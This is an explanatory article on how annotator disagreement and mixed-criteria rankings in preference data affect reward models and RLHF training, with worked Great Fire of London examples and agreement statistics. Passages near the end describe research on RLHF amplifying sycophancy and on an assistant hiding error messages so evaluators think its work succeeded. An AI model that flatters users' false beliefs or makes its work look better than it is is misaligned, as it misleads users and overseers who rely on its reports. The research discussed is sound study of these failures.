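# Annotator disagreement and mixed-criteria rankings in preference data: effects on reward models and labelling protocols that reduce them

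## How preference labels train a reward model

A preference dataset contains prompts to a language model, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer people preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, which are still the usual template: train the language model to imitate good answers, train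 a reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model.

Reward models learn from annotators' choices between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. But annotators often disagree, and each choice combines everything the annotator cared about, including accuracy, length and tone. As a result, a reward model can score a well-written false answer above a plain true one.

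### One pair of answers, from annotator to stored label

Suppose a user asks when and where the Great Fire of London started. Answer A reads: "1666, in a bakery on Pudding Lane." Answer B reads: "The Great Fire of London broke out in the early hours of 2 September 1665, in Thomas Farriner's bakery on Pudding Lane. Driven by a strong east wind, it burned for four days and destroyed St Paul's Cathedral." Everything in B is right except the year, so B is a fluent falsehood, a well-written answer that contains a factual error.

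An annotator now compares the two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a recent public example, contains more than 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip company NVIDIA. Annotators chose a whole number from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero for ties, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the internet to check facts. Suppose the annotator of the Great Fire pair doesn't check, picks 2 for "Response 2 is better", and correctly explains that B is more informative.

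At least three people label each pair in that dataset. The team keeps the three labels that lie closest together, averages them and rounds the result. Before training, most developers reduce this grade to a binary record of which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. In the Great Fire case, the reward model receives the prompt, B marked as chosen and A marked as rejected, with no note about the year.

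### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. To fit that number to a pile of choices, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and nearly all of them take it from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that B beats A be B's share of the total, p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can then be any number, and divide through:

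P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If B scores one point more than A, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Training runs the formula backwards, from recorded choices to scores. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

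loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model initially scores the correct answer, A, one point above B. It gives the recorded choice, B, a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the model's weights so that B's score rises relative to A's. Once B leads by a point, the loss has fallen to 0.31, and the gradient pushing B's score further above A's has shrunk from 0.73 to 0.27. The loss depends only on the two scores and the recorded choice, so the true date of the fire doesn't affect it.

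One bad pair does little harm on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 training prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A reward model learns whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected answers across the whole collection. If length and confidence do that more reliably than accuracy, the model can learn to score answers on length and confidence.

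The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a score has no absolute meaning. Ouyang's team had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. A high score means only that the model predicts the answer would win against lower-scoring ones, not that the answer is true or even good.

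The formula also assumes that a single number per answer can account for people's choices. This fails, for example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores reproduces all three majorities. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea that all preferences are measurable to Bentham's utilitarianism and earlier, and note that the social sciences have rarely settled in theory whether they are. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where the reward is a known and stable function, whereas human preferences change over time. Lambert regards Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation that worked early and remained in use.

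### Training the policy, with and without a reward model

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would drag the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible policy under that objective has a simple form:

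policy(answer) ∝ reference(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Suppose a reference model produces A and B equally often, and a reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, the ideal policy favours B over A by 73 to 27, the same split the reward model predicts among annotators. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost always produces B rather than A, even though more than a quarter of annotators would be expected to prefer A.

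Rafailov and colleagues used the same equation to remove the separate reward model. Solving it for r gives an answer's score as β times the logarithm of policy(answer) / reference(answer), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. The resulting method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. It is simpler and takes less compute, and in their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters it did at least as well as the older method. But DPO uses the same labels and relies on the same assumption about how people choose. With B marked as chosen, DPO trains the policy to prefer the 1665 answer over the correct one, and the developer has no separate reward model to test first.

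### Ratings instead of choices

Some reward models learn from ratings. Annotators mark each answer from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual marks, as in ordinary regression. A mark of 4 should stand for the same quality on any prompt, so these scores have a fixed scale.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) first compared the two approaches on matched data, with annotators who both rated and compared the same answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, regression on a helpfulness rating reached 93.0, plain Bradley–Terry 91.5, and a version of Bradley–Terry that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. Training the regression model further with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss gave the best result, 93.7. These gaps are small, and RewardBench is not very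 reliable. Wang and colleagues had abandoned it by 2025, partly because its correct mathematical answers were in one format and its incorrect ones in another, so a reward model could gain points from formatting alone.

Among pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so pairwise choices capture differences that five-point ratings are too coarse to show. Ratings make it easy to ask about several qualities separately, and the same annotators also rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. However, a single helpfulness rating can blend accuracy and presentation just as thoroughly as a single choice does.

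### Disagreement and mixed criteria

Annotators disagree when they give the same pair different labels. A mixed-criteria ranking combines several criteria into one overall preference without recording how much each one counted. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one score has to combine. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

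Two annotators can disagree even when they judge by a single criterion with a definite answer, such as which response gives the right year for the fire. One looks up the year and chooses A, while the other relies on a faulty memory and chooses B. If such mistakes are independent across annotators, they are random error, and combining several labels tends to cancel them.

Suppose five annotators judge which answer is better overall. All five notice the wrong year in B but decide that one digit matters less than the detail and the good prose, so all five choose B. None of them has made a mistake by their own standards. But the stored label records only "B chosen", not that all five thought B was the less accurate answer. Adding more annotators would not recover that information, because they would be answering the same question.

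Unanimous annotators can also be wrong. Suppose all five confuse the fire with the plague. They will choose B even if the question is strictly about accuracy, and the dataset will contain a false label with neither disagreement nor mixed criteria to reveal it. A filter that discards contested pairs will keep this shared error. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception held by half the population, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers. The aim is reasonable, but labels from the same population are a doubtful way to achieve it.

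InstructGPT's preference data had both annotator disagreement and mixed criteria. Its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but only one contractor labelled most comparisons, so the dataset could not show where most of the disagreements were. The instructions determined how annotators weighed the criteria. For the training labels, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. A careful annotator could therefore have chosen one answer under the training instructions and the other under the evaluation instructions without changing their mind about either.

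The InstructGPT researchers also suspected that the model hedged because of an instruction to annotators to reward epistemic humility. Annotators may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied at length that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Mixed-criteria labels still carry some information about accuracy. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

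### Human preference data in 2026

AI models can now label preference data, and many developers train on those labels. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that an AI label costs less than a cent, while a human label costs one to ten dollars or more. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. In 2025, Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data despite having the strongest models. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. This rule probably understates human bias, since a pool of annotators who all like confident prose is also biased.

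For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check instead of using preference labels. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this works only where the task has a clear ground truth. A program could check whether the Great Fire answers contain "1666", but not whether they are well told.

Scoring rubrics are meant to cover tasks that have no automatic check. A rubric for the Great Fire question might have one line for the correct year, one for the place and one for clarity. An AI judge marks each line, and a formula combines the marks into a single reward. This at least puts the criteria and their weights on record, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward now depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

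Developers also use preference labels to produce rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write a separate rubric for each research question, with human choices between reports as part of the reward. When the models were trained on those choices alone, their rubrics picked the preferred report about 65% of the time. This was close to the best result, which came from also rewarding the rubric's format and an AI judge's assessment of it. The paper concluded that human preferences were the primary signal.

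## What theory predicts when labels disagree or mix criteria

When annotators make random mistakes, a reward model still learns to score the better response higher, but by too small a margin. More labels correct much of this error. When many annotators miss the same error or let polish outweigh accuracy, the model can learn to score the worse response higher, and more labels only reinforce that preference. Both results follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

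### Random flips shrink the gap

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the correct Great Fire answer, A, to the polished false one, B. Now let each label flip with probability e for reasons that have nothing to do with the answers, such as a misclick. A label can favour A because the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Writing p for the true preference rate,

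observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If the true rate of preference for A is p = 0.9 and labels flip at random with probability e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry model converts a rate r into a score gap by taking its log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)). The true gap is 2.20 and the learned gap is 1.05, so A still scores higher, but by about half as much. If e is below 0.5, the observed rate is on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate, so with enough data random flips never reverse the order.

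Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. At a flip rate of 20%, a close call with p = 0.6 keeps about 60% of its gap, which falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A near-unanimous preference with p = 0.99 keeps less than a third, falling from 4.60 to 1.35. No learned gap can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, even if every annotator prefers A. The main effect of random error is therefore to hide how bad the worst answers are.

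It also makes labels less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses this flip model for direct preference optimisation. Its bound on the trained policy's error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Taken at face value, the bound implies that training needs about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as it does with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. Real training seems to tolerate considerable noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend found with clean labels kept its shape when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

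Chowdhury and colleagues also correct the loss for random label flips, which occur at rate e. They weight the loss for the recorded choice by 1 − e, subtract e times the loss for the opposite choice, and divide the result by 1 − 2e. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss from clean labels. The developer has to know e or tune it by trial, and e has to be the same for every pair, so the correction no longer works if annotators make more mistakes when the false answer is well written.

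Collecting repeated labels is the more familiar remedy. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that voters make mistakes independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each label independently favours A with probability 0.74, a majority of five favours A 89% of the time.

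Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show in *How many labelers do you have?* that a model fitted only to majority labels learns the confidence of the majority vote, which is higher than that of a single labeller. With m labellers, its scores are too large by a factor of roughly √m. In the Great Fire example, using the majority of five votes raises the learned gap from 1.05 to 2.05, which happens to be close to the true 2.20, but 25 votes would raise it above 5. Training on all the individual labels avoids this inflation and uses the data more efficiently, provided the assumed model of the labellers is right. When that model is wrong, Cheng and colleagues find majority labels more robust.

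### Different tastes and the Borda count

Condorcet's theorem applies only when there is a correct answer. An annotator's preference for short answers isn't a mistake, so adding more annotators won't correct it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and the criterion they had in mind.

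When labels disagree or mix criteria, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to them provably ranks answers by Borda count, named after a voting rule that awards points for each candidate's position on each ballot. Here an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers in the pool. When the training loss is at its minimum, the wins the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equal the wins that answer had in the data. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores must follow the same order as the average win rates.

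A win rate measures how many annotators prefer an answer but not how much they gain from it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. The first three rows show the benefit to each type. The last row assumes that annotators always choose what benefits them more and split ties evenly.

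| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary wins two thirds of its comparisons but has the lowest average benefit. Shirali's team let annotators choose with some randomness, which narrows the medium summary's lead without removing it.

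Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it, even though the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Similarly, a reward model would penalize a false date too little if most readers are browsing and a few are about to sit an exam.

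Even when people disagree, the Borda order matches the average-benefit order if their departures from the average benefit independently follow the same distribution for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average-benefit order from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to annotators who choose with some randomness, and conclude that a developer needs some record of who gave which label.

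Borda counts also depend on the mix of answers in the pool. In another of Shirali's examples, two types of user judge three answers, and raising the third answer's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, even though no user's preferences change. The swap occurs even with unlimited data. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial answers, so the problem may also arise in practice.

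In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit a population can lose by comparing the average utility of the best possible policy with that of the policy training produces. They assume that every user's utility lies between 0 and 1, and use s for how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. For large s, if each user supplies one comparison, any method can fall short by a factor of about s/2 in the worst case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can fall short by a factor of at least about s, and by a factor exponential in s when training includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ordinary populations should fare better than these worst cases.

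The Borda result assumes a reward model that can give any answer any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Such a reward, fitted with the usual loss, can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Developers normally train much more of the network than a final weighted sum, so their reward models are less constrained, but some constraints remain.

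The same mathematics applies when labels mix criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged about half the pairs by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. They evaluated reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful content. The harmful response scored higher on 3.7% of these prompts when the reward model was trained only on harmlessness labels, 52.4% when it was trained only on helpfulness labels, and 25.1% when it was trained on both.

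The team also trained reward models that output a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the two combined. Developers can therefore look for a drop in this percentage as a sign of mixed criteria. HH-RLHF is an unusually clean case, however, because each label was based on one criterion, whereas an annotator who gives an overall preference mixes criteria within a single judgment.

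### A model of missed errors

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about annotators. Every answer has one fixed value. Each annotator misjudges that value by their own amount and picks whichever answer looks better. The formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two misjudgments has the same logistic distribution for every pair, centred on zero. Missed errors violate this assumption because an annotator who misses an error always misjudges in favour of the false answer.

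A small model of the Great Fire pair illustrates the consequences. The plain true answer, A, is worth 0. The polished false answer, B, gains 1 unit for its polish but loses 2 if the annotator notices the wrong year, which happens with probability 0.3.

An annotator who notices sees A ahead by one unit and chooses it with probability σ(1), or 0.731. An annotator who doesn't notice sees B ahead by one unit and chooses A with probability 0.269. Overall,

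P(A preferred) = 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.408

The learned gap is log(0.408 / 0.592), or −0.37. Fully informed annotators would have put A ahead by 1. Random flips could have shrunk that lead but not reversed it.

A and B are chosen equally often when half the annotators notice the error. Doubling the penalty for a noticed error from 2 units to 4 lowers this break-even rate only to 34%. If 30% of annotators noticed the error, A would lose narrowly even with an infinite penalty. Everyone who noticed would choose A, as would 27% of those who didn't, for a total of 49%. Telling annotators to treat factual errors as disqualifying doesn't help those who miss the error.

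With a penalty of 4 units, ratings and comparisons would give opposite results. The average penalty is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 units, which is more than the 1 unit of polish, so a reward model fitted to ratings on an unlimited scale would learn the averages and put A ahead by 0.2. Comparisons put B ahead, since A wins only 47% of them. The minority who notice care a great deal but still have one vote each, as with the Borda count. Real rating scales often stop at five points, which may be too few to record a penalty that large.

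You can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators missed the error or forgave it. Suppose they all notice the wrong year but penalize it by only 0.63 units. A then trails by 0.37 for every annotator and again wins 41% of comparisons. Better fact-checking would help only the annotators who missed the error.

This model is deliberately crude, and its numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that everyone weighs polish and errors the same way, that their effects add up, and that annotators either notice an error fully or miss it entirely. It also assumes that polish doesn't affect the chance of noticing an error. B would do better than the model predicts if confident prose makes readers less suspicious, and worse if it prompts them to check.

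A reward model learns from many pairs at once, and it would learn a gap of −0.37 if every pair resembled this one. Real datasets also contain errors that annotators nearly always spot. If annotators notice an error 90% of the time, the true answer wins 68% of comparisons and the learned gap is +0.78. A reward model that can't tell obvious errors from subtle ones would learn a gap between these two values, while one that can could learn to penalise only the errors annotators catch.

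### Why a majority vote makes it worse

Using the majority vote of five annotators instead of one person's label is the standard precaution, but here it makes the labels worse. If each annotator notices the error independently with probability 0.3, a majority of five chooses A only 33% of the time, compared with 41% for a single annotator. The figure falls to about 17% with 25 annotators and about 3% with 101. This is the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem, in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A reward model trained on the five-person majority labels learns a gap of −0.71, nearly double the mistaken gap it learns from single-annotator labels.

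The assumption that annotators notice errors independently is optimistic. Annotators in one pool read the same instructions, went to similar schools and have the same few seconds per item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes like these make voters' mistakes correlated even when the voters never speak to each other. It also points out that people can be right more often than not overall but wrong more often than not on some misleading class of questions. A pool of annotators with an excellent average record could therefore do badly on the polished errors.

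In the extreme case, either the whole pool knows the year of the fire or nobody does. On 30% of errors like this one, everyone notices and a large majority picks A. On the other 70%, a large majority picks B. Adding annotators pushes the majority's error rate towards 70% and can't get it any lower. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances have pushed the typical voter below even odds of being right. If shared circumstances only add noise and never push voters that low, majority voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

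*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is worth. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, n voters count as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. In the all-or-nothing case, γ is about 0.19, so five annotators are worth roughly three independent ones, and a group of any size is worth at most 5.4. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that AI judges have the same problem.

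### Asking about accuracy alone

Suppose the developer asks which answer is more accurate and annotators ignore the prose. The 30% who notice the error now see A ahead by the full 2 units and choose it 88% of the time. The other 70% see no difference and guess. A therefore wins 61% of comparisons (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.5).

Annotators spot the error no more often than before, but those who miss it now choose between A and B with equal probability instead of picking B for its polish. The result matches random flips at a rate of 35%, since putting p = 0.88 and e = 0.35 into the flip formula also gives 61%. The separate question has turned a shared mistake into a random one, which repeated labels can correct. A majority of five now picks A 71% of the time.

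This benefit depends on annotators keeping style out of their accuracy judgments. The halo effect, the tendency for an overall or stylistic impression to influence the judgment of a separate criterion, can prevent this. If annotators count half a unit of B's polish towards its accuracy, nearly all the benefit is lost. If they count the whole unit, the developer pays for a separate question but gets the overall preference again.

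| Question asked | A wins if error noticed | A wins if error missed | A wins overall | Learned gap | Majority of five picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 73% | 27% | 41% | −0.37 | 33% |
| Which is more accurate? No halo | 88% | 50% | 61% | +0.47 | 71% |
| Which is more accurate? Halo of 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 51% | +0.04 | 52% |
| Which is more accurate? Halo of 1 | 73% | 27% | 41% | −0.37 | 33% |

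The true answer loses its lead at a halo of about 0.55 units. A higher noticing rate raises that threshold, and if annotators notice half the time, the true answer stays ahead for any halo below one unit. Fact-checking and separate questions therefore reinforce each other, but theory alone doesn't establish which helps more per dollar, because that depends on the noticing rate and halo of real annotators.

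### How training exploits the gap

A gap of −0.37 corresponds to a 59–41 split. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy trained with β = 1 reproduces that split, giving the false answer (B) slightly more often than the true one (A). But with the weaker drift penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become e^3.7, or about 40 to 1, and the policy produces B 98% of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. Suppose the reference model writes the polished falsehood 5% of the time and the plain truth otherwise. If the falsehood scores higher by any margin, best-of-16 returns it 56% of the time and best-of-64 96%. Random error that shrinks the gaps but preserves the order therefore does no harm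 here, while a reversed gap does a great deal of harm even if it is small.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any unwanted behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of exp(r / β), where r is an answer's reward, is higher for answers that show the behaviour than for answers that don't. Under light optimisation, this reduces to comparing average rewards. Under heavy optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few very highly rated answers that show the behaviour can make it more common even if such answers score lower on average. The size of the shift also depends on the reference model, and is small if that model almost never produces the behaviour.

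They tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the experiment is a useful check on how well their predictions hold in practice.

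Optimisation also changes which errors remain. In the worked model, an answer with an error that annotators notice 90% of the time scores 0.78 points lower than the plain truth, while an answer with an error they notice 30% of the time scores 0.37 points higher. A reward model that has learned this difference will train the policy to drop obvious errors and keep subtle ones. The next round of annotators will then find the remaining errors harder to catch.

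Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *When Your AIs Deceive You* by modelling evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In their main example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages, and an evaluator who sees a clean log assumes that all went well. Training then maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator. They prove that when the resulting policy falls short of the truly best one, it must make its work look better than it is, spend effort on making a good impression at the expense of the task, or both. A wrong year that an evaluator misses in a confidently written paragraph has the same effect as a hidden error message.

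If the developer knew exactly what the evaluators had failed to see, a corrected reward model could sometimes recover the true reward, but Lang and colleagues show that in other cases the ambiguity would remain. Shapira's team propose a more direct remedy. They subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement. Doing the same for fluent falsehoods would require a reliable detector of factual errors, which a developer could instead use to check the labels.

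## Measuring how often annotators agree

Few developers can reliably detect factual errors, so they usually check preference labels against other labels by giving the same pairs of answers to two or more people and reporting how often those people agree. Even 100% agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right. Agreement usually falls between 60% and 80%, and it depends heavily on how the developer treats ties and which answers people compare.

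### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Part of it is luck, since two people who chose between A and B by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part. If a is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Chance agreement, c, depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators choose A in half of their pairwise comparisons, c = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa simplifies to 2a − 1, where a is the raw agreement rate, so the two measures carry the same information. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 if their choices were balanced.

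Fleiss's kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators per item and estimates chance agreement from all their labels pooled. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, at least three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428, which equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate.

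Conventions differ on whether 0.428 is good. The paper calls it "moderate", following Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) cites a stricter rule, under which a value below 0.667 doesn't support even tentative conclusions. If annotators choose each of two answers equally often, they need 83% raw agreement to reach 0.667, and few preference datasets reach that level.

### Ordinal scores and rare error flags

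Plain kappa treats a rating of 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. The quadratic-weighted form charges each disagreement the square of its size, so a one-point difference costs 1 and a four-point difference costs 16:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Weighted kappa suits ordinal scores, including graded preferences such as "slightly better" and "much better", because it counts near misses as partial agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), pairs of annotators rated the same chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched exactly 36% of the time and were within a point 72% of the time. The annotators used all five scores fairly evenly, so chance alone would produce about 20% exact matches, and unweighted kappa would be about 0.2. The quadratic-weighted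 kappa was 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The measure of disagreement can be chosen to suit the labels. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits preference datasets, where different people usually label different items. When labels are unordered and none are missing, it is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) got 0.373 for both in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of Chinese paintings.

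Raw agreement is especially misleading when annotators rarely flag errors. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for factual errors. Both flag 1 answer, both clear 91, and each flags 4 that the other clears. Raw agreement is 92%. But each annotator flags only 5% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different term for chance agreement. For yes-or-no flags, that term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average flag rate. Here it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.825 / 0.905, or 0.91.

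AC1 suits rare flags in that it doesn't drop sharply when nearly every answer is clean, but its high value comes from those clean answers. If the two annotators had never flagged the same answer, with 92 answers cleared by both and the same 8 splits, AC1 would still be 0.91, while kappa would fall to −0.04. A developer who wants to know whether flags are repeatable should also report how often both annotators flag the same answer. In the original example, 9 answers received a flag from at least one annotator, and only 1 of those received a flag from both.

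In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5% but kappa was 0. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used AC1 to measure agreement between crowdworkers who flagged ten types of error in model outputs. AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which are much easier to spot.

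### Agreement in published datasets

Excluding ties can raise measured agreement by nearly 20 points. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to 80 questions. The annotators agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Part of the rise is due to chance agreement, which is about 33% with three options and 50% with two. But kappa, which corrects for chance, also rises from roughly 0.44 to 0.62, because excluding ties removes many of the closest pairs.

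Ties account for much of the disagreement in other datasets too. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, can vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, compared visitors' votes with those of PhD students and found 56% agreement with ties included and 72% without them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements were between an annotator who chose a tie and one who picked a winner. That study had also dropped one of its six annotators for agreeing less with the others, which raises the agreement figures for the remaining five.

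*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports low agreement on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, even after the team dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. On 320 test comparisons, Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, equivalent to a kappa of 0.26 if both choices are equally common. The team had largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

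That 63% and the kappa of 0.50 sometimes set beside it measure different things. The kappa comes from a later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, in which Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the chosen answers in the harmlessness data into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful ones. They then relabelled 400 of the answers, and the kappa measures how consistently they sorted them, not agreement about preferences. The two rounds put almost the same number of answers in the "unhelpful" class, 184 and 183, even though kappa was only 0.50, so matching totals can hide a good deal of disagreement about individual answers.

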